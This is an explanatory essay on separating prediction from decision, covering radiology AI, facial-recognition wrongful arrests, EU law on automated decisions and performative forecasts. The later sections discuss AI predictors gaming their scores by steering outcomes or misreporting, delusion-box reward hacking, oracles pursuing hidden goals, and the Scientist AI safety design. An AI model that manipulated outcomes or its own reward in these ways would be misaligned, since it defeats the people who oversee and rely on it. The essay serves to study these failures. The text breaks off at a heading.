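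The classical argument for separation assumes that one component combines all the evidence into a single probability and another weighs the consequences of acting on it. A radiologist with an AI report and a patient's history has to do both, because the AI's number covers only the image. In the experiment, the errors arose when radiologists combined the evidence. Even a perfectly calibrated report would not prevent these errors, because calibration doesn't show how much of the evidence behind a number the reader already has. The radiologists knew that the AI had used only the X-ray, but that wasn't enough for them to correct for the overlap.

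### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. They calculated the best way to divide cases of possible airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming each reading by a radiologist costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should be involved in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's report. If radiologists updated correctly on the AI's report, they would work with the AI far more often.

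This policy brings back the fixed threshold for every case that goes to the AI alone. That is acceptable here only because someone has measured how the AI and the radiologists perform in each range of the AI's reports. The exact shares would probably change with a newer AI system, and the researchers considered one condition at a time. They also caution that radiologists may behave differently once they know that only certain cases reach them.

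Another way to avoid the error is to reverse the roles. The radiologist reads the image and the history without the AI and states a probability, and a program combines it with the AI's probability. The researchers calculated the figure of 0.88 this way. The radiologist becomes part of the perception system and no longer has to judge how much the two sources overlap, since the program can learn that from past cases. Agarwal and colleagues leave this arrangement for future work because a radiologist might start to shade the stated probability to get the decision they want. It is hard to get an unbiased report from a person who cares about the resulting action, or from a detector whose training penalizes hard stops.

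Training might also help, but it is not obvious who needs it. About 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with the AI, but neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which ones. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. This makes sense, because someone who doesn't know how reliable they are can't tell when to defer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, cites two papers that found automation neglect.

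An experiment with past cases might still misrepresent ordinary practice, where radiologists use the same tool for months. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied a system in clinical use for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. Disagreement between the radiologists and the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off, though radiologists continued to differ from one another. According to the paper, the initial fall could mean either that the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or that they had begun to follow it uncritically. If a radiologist's disagreement with the AI falls from 10 to 4 per cent of scans, the radiologist might be making fewer errors or catching fewer of the AI's, and distinguishing the two requires the true diagnoses.

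### A face match that is only a lead

Police use of facial recognition gives clearer examples of people following a report too closely. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software searches a database for similar faces. Officially, a match is a lead for investigators to check, not grounds for arrest.

Suppose the database contains a million faces, and the software wrongly matches an innocent face once in a million comparisons. That sounds extremely reliable, but

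1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

so an average search produces one false candidate. If the culprit is in the database half the time, and the software always finds a culprit who is there, the average search also produces half a true candidate. The share of candidates who are guilty is therefore

0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3

(If a search returns exactly one candidate, the chance that it is the culprit is one in two. Searches that return several candidates pull the average down.)

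| Faces in the database | False candidates per search | Share of candidates who are guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 33% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 5% |

A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but even if the culprit were always among the ten million, only one candidate in eleven would be guilty. Poor images also produce more false candidates. If a blurred security-camera frame raises the false-match rate to ten in a million, a search of one million faces yields ten false candidates, as many as the search of ten million.

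A detective can do much better than these figures by checking the lead. Suppose 90 per cent of culprits, but only 5 per cent of false candidates, live within easy reach of the crime. If a candidate has a one-in-three chance of being the culprit before the check, living nearby raises it to 90 per cent and living far away lowers it to 5 per cent. The software's only information about the crime is the picture, so a check like this adds the independent evidence that the human is there to provide.

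Some officers have not made such checks. The AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* reports that Robert Dillon, a Florida man, lived more than 300 miles from the city where the crime took place and said he had never been there. He spent a night in jail and put up the title to his truck for bond. The state attorney filed no charges, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, and Dillon has since sued.

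Police in Missouri arrested Christopher Gatlin after facial recognition misidentified him in a case from December 2020. He spent more than 16 months in jail, and prosecutors did not drop the charges until March 2024, according to the AI Incident Database, which draws on a *Washington Post* investigation. The investigation found that police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after relying on matches without enough corroboration. A Louisiana sheriff agreed to pay $200,000 to a Georgia man who had spent nearly a week in jail because of a false match, according to a news report listed in the same database.

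The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization that has represented some of the victims, has the longest public list of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, who lost her job as a result and is still recovering five years later, and counts at least thirteen other people wrongfully arrested. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* also lists hers as the fourteenth documented case in the United States.

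The fourteen wrongful arrests on the list show that the human check sometimes fails badly, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them. The *Washington Post* found that police had arrested hundreds of people after facial recognition linked them to a crime, but that police seldom disclose their use of it, so many of those arrested never learn about the match. The list therefore probably omits some wrongful arrests. It also omits cases in which a detective checked a false match and dropped it, since those lead to no arrest.

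Most of the known victims are Black, although Dillon is white. The ACLU attributes this to biased algorithms. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that most algorithms have shown bias in US government tests, but the top-ranked ones now show very small differences between groups. An average false-match rate can hide such a difference. If the rate is one in a million overall but three in a million for one group, a search of a million faces from that group yields three false candidates, and only one candidate in seven is guilty.

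### Why a line-up doesn't settle it

Police often look for a second piece of evidence, but the one they choose depends on the first. They show a witness the photograph the software matched, along with five "filler" photographs of other people, and ask the witness to pick out the culprit. The ACLU of Minnesota points out that the software selected the photograph because it resembles the culprit, so a witness is likely to pick it even if the match is false. It says Detroit police obtained warrants to arrest Porcha Woodruff, Michael Oliver and Robert Williams based only on a false match and an identification of this kind.

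Suppose a witness picks a guilty candidate 80 per cent of the time. If an innocent suspect came from an ordinary tip-off and looked no more like the culprit than the fillers did, the witness might pick him 10 per cent of the time. But if the software chose him for his resemblance, that figure might be 60 per cent. Starting from a one-in-three chance that the match is right:

| How an innocent suspect came to be in the line-up | Likelihood ratio of being picked | Probability of guilt afterwards |
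|---|---|---|
| through a tip-off unrelated to appearance | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 80% |
| through a search for similar faces | 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.3 | 40% |

A detective who treats the line-up as independent will be 80 per cent confident in the case when the evidence supports only 40. The radiologists made the same mistake when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. The radiologists gave the software's report too little weight, while such a detective gives it too much, so a single instruction to trust the software more, or less, would not fix both errors. Recording the evidence behind each judgement might help both.

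Rules can also reduce the number of false candidates by limiting searches. In Detroit, where Williams's lawsuit ended in a settlement in 2024, searches have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). If each search still produces one false candidate, the number of innocent people put at risk has fallen by about as much. The figure doesn't show whether detectives handle the remaining matches any better.

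### When a score counts as a decision

European courts had to settle whether an organization that only produces a probability is making a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet payment commitments and gives it to banks. SCHUFA appeared to fall outside the article because the banks decide whether to lend.

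The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Case C‑634/21* (December 2023). According to the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case said banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" if the score was too low.

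In a passage quoted by Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court also warned of a gap in legal protection if the agency's score counted only as preparation and the bank's refusal as the only decision. A company could then escape Article 22 by splitting an automated decision between two organizations, with one processing the data and the other deciding.

The Court's test depends on what the recipient does with the report, not on how engineers drew the boundary. Suppose the agency gives two banks the same scores, calculated in the same way. One bank refuses 98 per cent of applicants with low scores, while the other reviews their income and savings and refuses 60 per cent. The agency has almost certainly made an automated decision about the first bank's applicants, but may not have made one about the second's. To tell whether Article 22 applies to it, the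 agency therefore needs to know how its customers use the scores, and not only how its own software works.

A bank might draw strongly on a score because its staff have stopped thinking, or because they have checked thousands of cases and found nothing that improves on it. Refusal rates can't distinguish these explanations, just as a fall in disagreement couldn't for pulmonary embolism. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it is clearer that SCHUFA produces the score automatically than that the score is a decision. But under the ruling, if the score determines the outcome, the applicant gets the protections that apply to automated decisions, whatever the staff's reason for relying on it.

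Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. The prohibition has exceptions, and Michalsons explains that the Court sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exception covers credit scoring. In February 2025, in another credit-scoring case (C‑203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria), the Court of Justice held that a person subject to such a decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

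### A duty to keep people able to disagree

The EU's AI Act tries to make the human check effective. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

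Awareness may not help much. The radiologists in the experiment knew what evidence the AI had used and still counted it twice. Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance on the output. The duty to enable correct interpretation could cover under-reliance, but a company that trained its staff only to distrust the software might comply with the clause on automation bias while making the staff's decisions worse.

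Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. As with a second detector, a second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, and both may accept the same lookalike as a match. The rule would protect people better if one reviewer checked evidence other than the face, which the article doesn't require.

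It also allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the two-person rule is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception covers the kind of use behind the American arrests. Police might reasonably want it when searching for someone about to commit an attack. They seem to have no need for it in an ordinary theft case, where a second check takes an hour and a mistake can put somebody in jail.

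None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records the law's publication on 24 July 2026, and the law came into force three days later.

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
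|---|---|
| uses listed in Annex III, including law enforcement and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| systems already in use, intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already in use when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring program without Article 14 ever applying to it, although the SCHUFA ruling already does.

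Regulators will also need a way to tell whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check this. DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse every case where a person overrides the system. These records are useful, but a low override rate could result from an excellent system or from inattentive staff.

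A more informative test would mix cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, some with correct reports and some with wrong ones. If the reviewers caught all 29 wrong reports, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that they catch more than about 90 per cent of errors of that kind. The correct reports are needed too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would also catch all 29.

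## Can a predictor remain an observer when its reports change what happens?

A regulator can test reviewers on cases with known answers because the reports don't change those answers. Face recognition software, for example, doesn't change whether a face belongs to the culprit. Forecasts, however, often change what happens. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because acting on them changes the chance of what they predict. Even if engineers build such a predictor as a separate module and train it only for accuracy, it will still affect the events it describes.

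### Accurate reports and good outcomes

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a predictor whose reports change what happens. A predictor is performatively stable if, in the world that results from its use, no other predictor would be more accurate, so retraining it on new data from that world does not change it. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected error when each candidate is tested in the world that its own reports produce.

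Suppose that a forecast of 50 per cent gives a bank a 60 per cent chance of suffering a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. Each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to that chance. (The numbers adapt a coin-tossing example from the same paper.)

| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.500 | lowest chance of a run |
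| 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 | stable |
| 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 | optimal |

The optimal forecast, meaning the one that minimises prediction error, overstates the chance of a run. Overstating it makes a run slightly more likely, and an event closer to certainty is easier to predict. This gain in predictability more than makes up for the inaccuracy. The depositors would be better off with the forecast of 0 per cent, even though it is badly wrong.

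### A run that happens because people expect it

Now suppose that depositors react more abruptly, so that a run follows with probability 0.9 if the stated probability is 50 per cent or more, and with probability 0.1 if it is lower. The table also covers a second bank, where the effect is reversed because a high forecast prompts the central bank to guarantee deposits.

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Expected squared error | Chance of a run, reversed effect | Expected squared error, reversed effect |
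|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.73 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.13 | 90% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.13 | 10% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.73 |

At the first bank, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent are both self-consistent, meaning that each is accurate once people have reacted to it. Both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor gives. The choice depends on something else, such as the starting point of training or a tie-breaking rule in the code. If the developers also reward the predictor very slightly for attracting readers, and alarming forecasts attract more, that reward is enough to select the 90 per cent forecast, which makes a run likely.

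Exact ties are rare, but accuracy is no better a guide without them. If a high forecast caused a run with probability 0.95, its error would fall to 0.0475, and a predictor that minimized error would bring about the run. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a bank-run example in which the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are self-consistent. But a forecast of 100 per cent has the lowest expected squared error, 0.054, even though it is inaccurate and harms the bank by making a run about 95 per cent likely.

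At the second bank, no forecast is self-consistent. A forecast of 50 per cent has the lowest error, even though the true chance is then 10 per cent. Retraining doesn't help. A predictor that forecasts 10 per cent will observe runs 90 per cent of the time and raise its forecast to 90, then observe runs 10 per cent of the time and lower it again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps. Here they would bring the forecast close to 50 per cent, but the true chance would keep jumping between 10 and 90.

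The sudden jump at 50 per cent causes this problem. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) recounts that Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, proved in 1954 that a correct public prediction can exist even when people react to it. Their proofs assume that the reaction varies continuously with the prediction. If the chance of a run fell steadily from 90 to 10 per cent as the forecast rose from 0 to 100 per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent would be accurate.

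People sometimes change their behaviour to match a prediction that isn't based on any information about them. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants chose to take one box or two in each of five rounds, and after each round saw whether an AI had predicted their choice. The AI followed a fixed policy and learned nothing. When it always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because participants took two boxes more often. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same.

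### A prognosis that takes away the treatment

In medicine, a self-fulfilling prediction can harm patients even when the model does well on the usual checks. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only the patients for whom a model predicts the longest survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to radiotherapy.

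Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy doubles six-month survival for the fast-growing kind but does nothing for the other.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model ranks patients better than before because the group it predicted would do badly does even worse.

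van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens, in a setting with two groups of patients and a yes-or-no treatment. They assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that doctors now treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome in either group, the area under the curve can't fall. The new policy does harm exactly when it withdraws a treatment that was helping a group or introduces one that hurts it. In the radiotherapy case, both sets of conditions hold.

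Only one group's treatment changes under these assumptions, so a hospital can work out from the change in the area whether the model helped.

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the area rises | If the area falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| patients with a good prognosis | everyone | harm | benefit |
| patients with a good prognosis | no one | benefit | harm |
| patients at high risk | everyone | benefit | harm |
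| patients at high risk | no one | harm | benefit |

The last row covers a common use of risk models. If doctors give a preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack and the drug works, the high-risk group has fewer heart attacks and the model ranks patients less well. A hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients might withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

Calibration gives more warning. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20 per cent survive after the change. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated only if, for each group, the treatment stays the same or has no effect. A model that passes the calibration test both times has therefore not changed anybody's outcome. If a model fails the second test, the direction of the error is informative,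 but changes in other treatments or in the patients could also explain the error. The paper therefore recommends a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others.

The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, without patient data. Still, the simulations produced harmful models whose scores rose under ordinary treatment effects. Doctors do use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

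### Decisions that hide their own errors

A decision can also leave the outcome unchanged but prevent anyone from observing it. When a lender refuses someone a loan, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid it.

Suppose a bank lends when the probability of repayment is at least 85 per cent. Its model estimates 80 per cent for self-employed applicants, but the true figure is 90. The bank refuses them all, collects no data about them, and retrains the model on everyone else, so the estimate stays at 80. If the model had instead estimated 90 per cent when the true figure was 80, the bank would have lent, seen the defaults and corrected the estimate. Retraining therefore removes errors that favour applicants and preserves errors that count against them. A calibration test on the bank's records would find nothing wrong, because the records contain no refused applicants.

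Partial refusals distort the model in the other direction. Suppose half of the self-employed applicants have savings, which loan officers check but which aren't in the model's data. Those with savings repay 95 per cent of the time and the others 75 per cent. If the officers lend only to those with savings, the records show 95 per cent repayment among the self-employed. A model retrained on those records will predict 95 per cent for all self-employed applicants, because the officers' decisions determined whose repayments were recorded. If the bank then replaced its officers with the model, it would lend to everyone in the group, and the default rate would triple from 5 to 15 per cent.

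*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar case with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses it to patients whose predicted survival is below 10 per cent, and the technology then improves, the records will never show that these patients' chances have improved. This can happen even if the prediction was right when it was first made. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that even when a patient would have died anyway, acting on the prediction prevents doctors from learning whether it was right.

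*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a model should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves it with less data. This would stop the model from becoming more confident in its own past judgements, but it wouldn't show what would have happened to the people refused. To find that out, the bank has to lend to some applicants it would normally reject, which the predictor can't do for it. If a repaid loan earns 15 and a default loses 85, the model predicts an average loss of 5 on each trial loan, when the true average is a gain of 5.

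### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

One proposed fix is to have the predictor predict what would happen if nobody read its report. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such a system a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains, a subsystem occasionally erases the answer before any user sees it. If developers grade the oracle only when this happens, it can't improve its grade by influencing readers.

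The design removes the oracle's incentive to cause a bank run, but an honest forecast can still cause one. In the bank-run example, suppose the chance of a run would be 20 per cent without a forecast. The oracle then has one correct answer, 20 per cent, and 10 and 90 are no longer tied. Publishing that answer lowers the chance to 10 per cent, so the forecast is slightly wrong but harmless. If rumours have already raised the chance to 60 per cent, the correct answer is 60, and publishing it raises the chance to 90.

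At the bank with the reversed effect, forecasting a 60 per cent chance of a run leads the central bank to guarantee deposits, and the chance drops to 10 per cent. The forecast works as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

Heitzig objects that anyone who has read the answer knows its premise is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. This is a good objection when the reader wants to know what will happen, but a weaker one when the reader wants to know what will happen without intervention. Even then, the central bank would also need to know the chance of a run if it does intervene. Erasing real answers also means that some urgent ones may be lost, and if the subsystem erases one answer in 100, developers need 30,000 forecasts to get 300 they can grade. The 2021 design avoids these problems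 by erasing answers only inside the system's model of the world, but it relies on that model being right about hypothetical readers.

### Predicting what follows each action

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that give a separate probability of an outcome for each possible action. In a simplified Covid-19 example, a forecast of many infections leads to social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few infections leads to no distancing and many infections. Both forecasts turn out to be wrong, but the conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does.

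Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if the report influences the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor affects both. If engineers know only which factors can influence which, they have this guarantee in no other case.

Suppose that a bank in serious trouble has a 30 per cent chance of a run with an emergency loan and a 95 per cent chance without one, and that only the central bank sees these forecasts. Both stay true whether or not the central bank lends. It can apply its own view of the costs, and lend if the loan costs less than 65 per cent of the harm a run would do. Conditional forecasts thus restore much of the original separation between predicting and deciding. But if depositors also see the 95 per cent forecast, they may withdraw their money before the central bank decides. The report then affects the outcome independently of the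 loan. Conditioning the forecast on the depositors' withdrawals as well would not help, because those withdrawals are the run it is supposed to predict.

Grading creates a further problem, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked against an outcome. An honest predictor's expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if the central bank lends and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 if it doesn't. The predictor can get the lower error by falsely reporting a 96 per cent chance of a run even with the loan. The central bank then sees no point in lending, so nobody can check the false forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail for performative forecasts, even when a correct conditional forecast exists.

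The central bank could remove this incentive by choosing at random, giving every action some chance, and dividing each grade by the probability of the action taken. If it took an action that had a 1 per cent chance, the forecast for that action would count 100 times as much, so the predictor could gain nothing by steering the choice. But the central bank would occasionally have to let a bank fail that it could have saved.

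The predictor's grade could instead depend on how well things turn out, with a proper scoring rule added to keep the numbers accurate. Boeken and colleagues show that such a grade can reward correct forecasts. But it also gives the predictor an incentive to influence the outcome and brings the central bank's costs into its training, both of which the separation was meant to avoid.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making predictors compete. Each predictor's grade is its own score minus its rival's, so steering the central bank towards a more predictable outcome makes the task easier for both and gives neither an advantage. The paper proves that only this kind of zero-sum competition lets a decision-maker get honest forecasts and always take the best action. In a small simulation, predictors trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes, even where the setting encouraged it. The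 argument depends on the predictors competing, but two copies of one model might make the same mistakes or find ways to cooperate.

### Scoring rules for predictors with influence

When depositors read the forecast, developers can try changing the score instead of the question. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecast q has an expected squared error of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). When the forecast affects the event, p depends on q, so the predictor can reduce the second term by choosing a forecast that makes the event more predictable. Boeken and colleagues show that a score based on an unbiased estimate of the first term alone makes correct forecasts optimal.

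For a yes-or-no event, developers can form such an estimate from two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, that follow the same forecast:

expected value of (q − y₁)(q − y₂) = (q − p)²

Under this score, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent both have an expected penalty of zero. If a high forecast instead made the probability of a run 95 per cent, the same would be true of forecasts of 10 and 95 per cent. The predictor therefore no longer gains by causing a run, but the score doesn't discourage it from causing one either. The developers would also need two similar banks whose depositors react separately to the same forecast, but bank runs tend to spread from one bank to another.

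Oesterheld and colleagues looked for proper scoring rules that need only one outcome. They prove that under ordinary rules, when a forecast influences the outcome smoothly, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, apart from forecasts of certainty. For yes-or-no events, they construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the resulting probability, provided that a small change in the forecast never has an outsized effect. The sudden jump in the bank-run example breaks this condition, but their smooth version of the example meets it.

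Guaranteeing accurate forecasts requires very uneven incentives. Suppose a one-point change in the forecast moves the chance of a run by at most one point, and developers want forecasts accurate to within one point. Under the rule in the proof, a small error near 67 per cent then counts about 4,000 times as much as the same error near 50 per cent. A predictor trained this way might learn very little about the cases near 50. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, such as no run, a partial run and a full run, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

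These rules still favour some self-consistent forecasts over others. In the smooth example, the rule from the proof favours the forecast near 90 per cent if the developers list "run" first, and the one near 10 per cent if they list "no run" first. The developers can therefore avoid the run, but only by deciding in advance which outcome is better and building that judgement into the score.

### Leaving the choice to a rule or to history

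Heitzig considers any choice among self-consistent forecasts an act and proposes that the predictor instead report a set of probabilities determined by a rule. The predictor reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on any part of the set or received no answer. To find this set, it starts with the chance of a run if it gives no answer, adds the chance that would result from reporting that number, and continues until no new probabilities appear.

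If the chance without an answer is 20 per cent, the set is 10 and 20 per cent. If the chance is 60 per cent, the set is 60 and 90 per cent. The method works even at the bank with the reversed effect, where no single number works. If that bank's depositors and central bank react to the highest number in a set, and the chance without an answer is 60 per cent, the set is 10, 60 and 90 per cent.

The smallest set can omit self-consistent forecasts, so Heitzig also offers a version that includes them all. At the first bank, where the chance of a run is 20 per cent if the predictor gives no answer, this version gives 10, 20 and 90 per cent. If depositors react to the highest number, publishing this set raises the chance of a run to 90 per cent, although the predictor made no choice. The predictor would also have to estimate how people react to many sets that nobody has published.

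Developers can also leave the selection to repeated retraining. They fit the predictor to observed outcomes, publish its forecasts, collect new outcomes and fit it again, without rewarding it for its effect on those outcomes. The Scientist AI proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) likewise lets a predictor forecast the effects of its own outputs without rewarding it for those effects in training. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if retraining converges, it converges on a self-consistent forecast, and that the starting point helps determine which one. At the first bank, a predictor that starts at 30 per cent moves to 10 and stays there, while one that starts at 70 moves to 90.

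A stable predictor can still be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable predictors settle on the one with the highest error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events while its forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. A predictor first trained on records from a banking crisis could therefore prolong the crisis while its forecasts stayed perfectly calibrated.

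## Can an advanced AI be trained to predict without a stake in the outcome?

A predictor has a stake in the outcome if its reward depends on what happens after it reports. In the bank-run example, a small reward for attracting readers was enough to select the forecast that made a run likely. The problem gets worse as predictors become more capable, because they have more ways to influence the evidence used to calculate their reward.

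Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined an extreme case. They imagined an agent, meaning a system that chooses its actions to maximize some quantity, with access to a "delusion box" that can rewrite its observations before they reach it. Suppose that the agent's reward at each step is a number between 0 and 1 and forms part of what it observes. Let p be the probability, in the agent's view, that it has such a box, and let r be the average reward it can earn without using it. Then, per step:

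expected reward from using the box > p

expected reward from not using it < p × r + (1 − p)

The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 67 per cent if r is 0.5. From then on, it shows itself the maximum reward whatever is happening in the world. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in what they maximize.

| What the agent maximizes | Does it keep using the box? | Reason |
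|---|---|---|
| reward | yes | it can show itself the maximum reward |
| reaching a goal defined by its observations | yes | it can show itself the goal achieved |
| correct predictions of its next observation | yes | it can replace the world with a predictable sequence |
| knowledge of its environment | no | the box would hide what it could still learn |

Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent is rewarded only for accuracy, but that still gives it a stake in the outcome, because it can become more accurate by making its observations easier to predict. Their arguments are informal and concern idealized agents that no computer could run, so they don't establish how a real system would behave. They also apply only to agents that choose actions to improve their future score. A predictor trained only to explain existing records can't improve its score this way.

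### From a locked box to a predictor without preferences

An older safety proposal is to build an oracle, an AI restricted to answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. An oracle with goals of its own could pursue them through its answers, and the people controlling it would have to recognize and block every attempt.

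The Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio's safety organization LawZero, is an attempt to build advanced AI without creating goals that no designer specified. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues trace much of the danger from advanced AI to such goals. A network that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Further training on people's approval then rewards the network for how its answers affect the people judging them. The Scientist AI changes both the data and the training, and surrounds the resulting predictor with code that can withhold its answers.

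### Separating facts from what people said

Before training, software sorts every record into one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that has been run, or a proven statement. Almost everything else is a communication act, which the software stores with its source and date. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The record shows that the company made the statement, and the predictor has to work out separately whether the product is safe.

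Suppose that half of all such products are safe, and that companies claim safety for 99 per cent of the safe ones and 90 per cent of the unsafe ones. A model that imitated the companies would call a product safe 94.5 per cent of the time. But the claim is weak evidence, and the probability that a product is safe once its maker has said so is only

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.52

If a laboratory test passes 90 per cent of safe products and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, a pass raises a product's probability of being safe to 0.91.

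The data will seldom show directly whether a product is safe, so a second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. When somebody has made a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among these statements, and the predictor must give it a probability. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to favour factual explanations because one fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what many authors have written in many places.

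This is an assumption about how networks learn. A network might instead treat "the product is safe" as meaning "most people would say the product is safe". Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim, and by checking that answers stay the same under translation and paraphrase. They specify what the sorting software must do but give no algorithm for it. They also require the predictor to learn only from sorted data, so developers would have to train a large model from scratch rather than start from an existing language model.

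### Training on a fixed record

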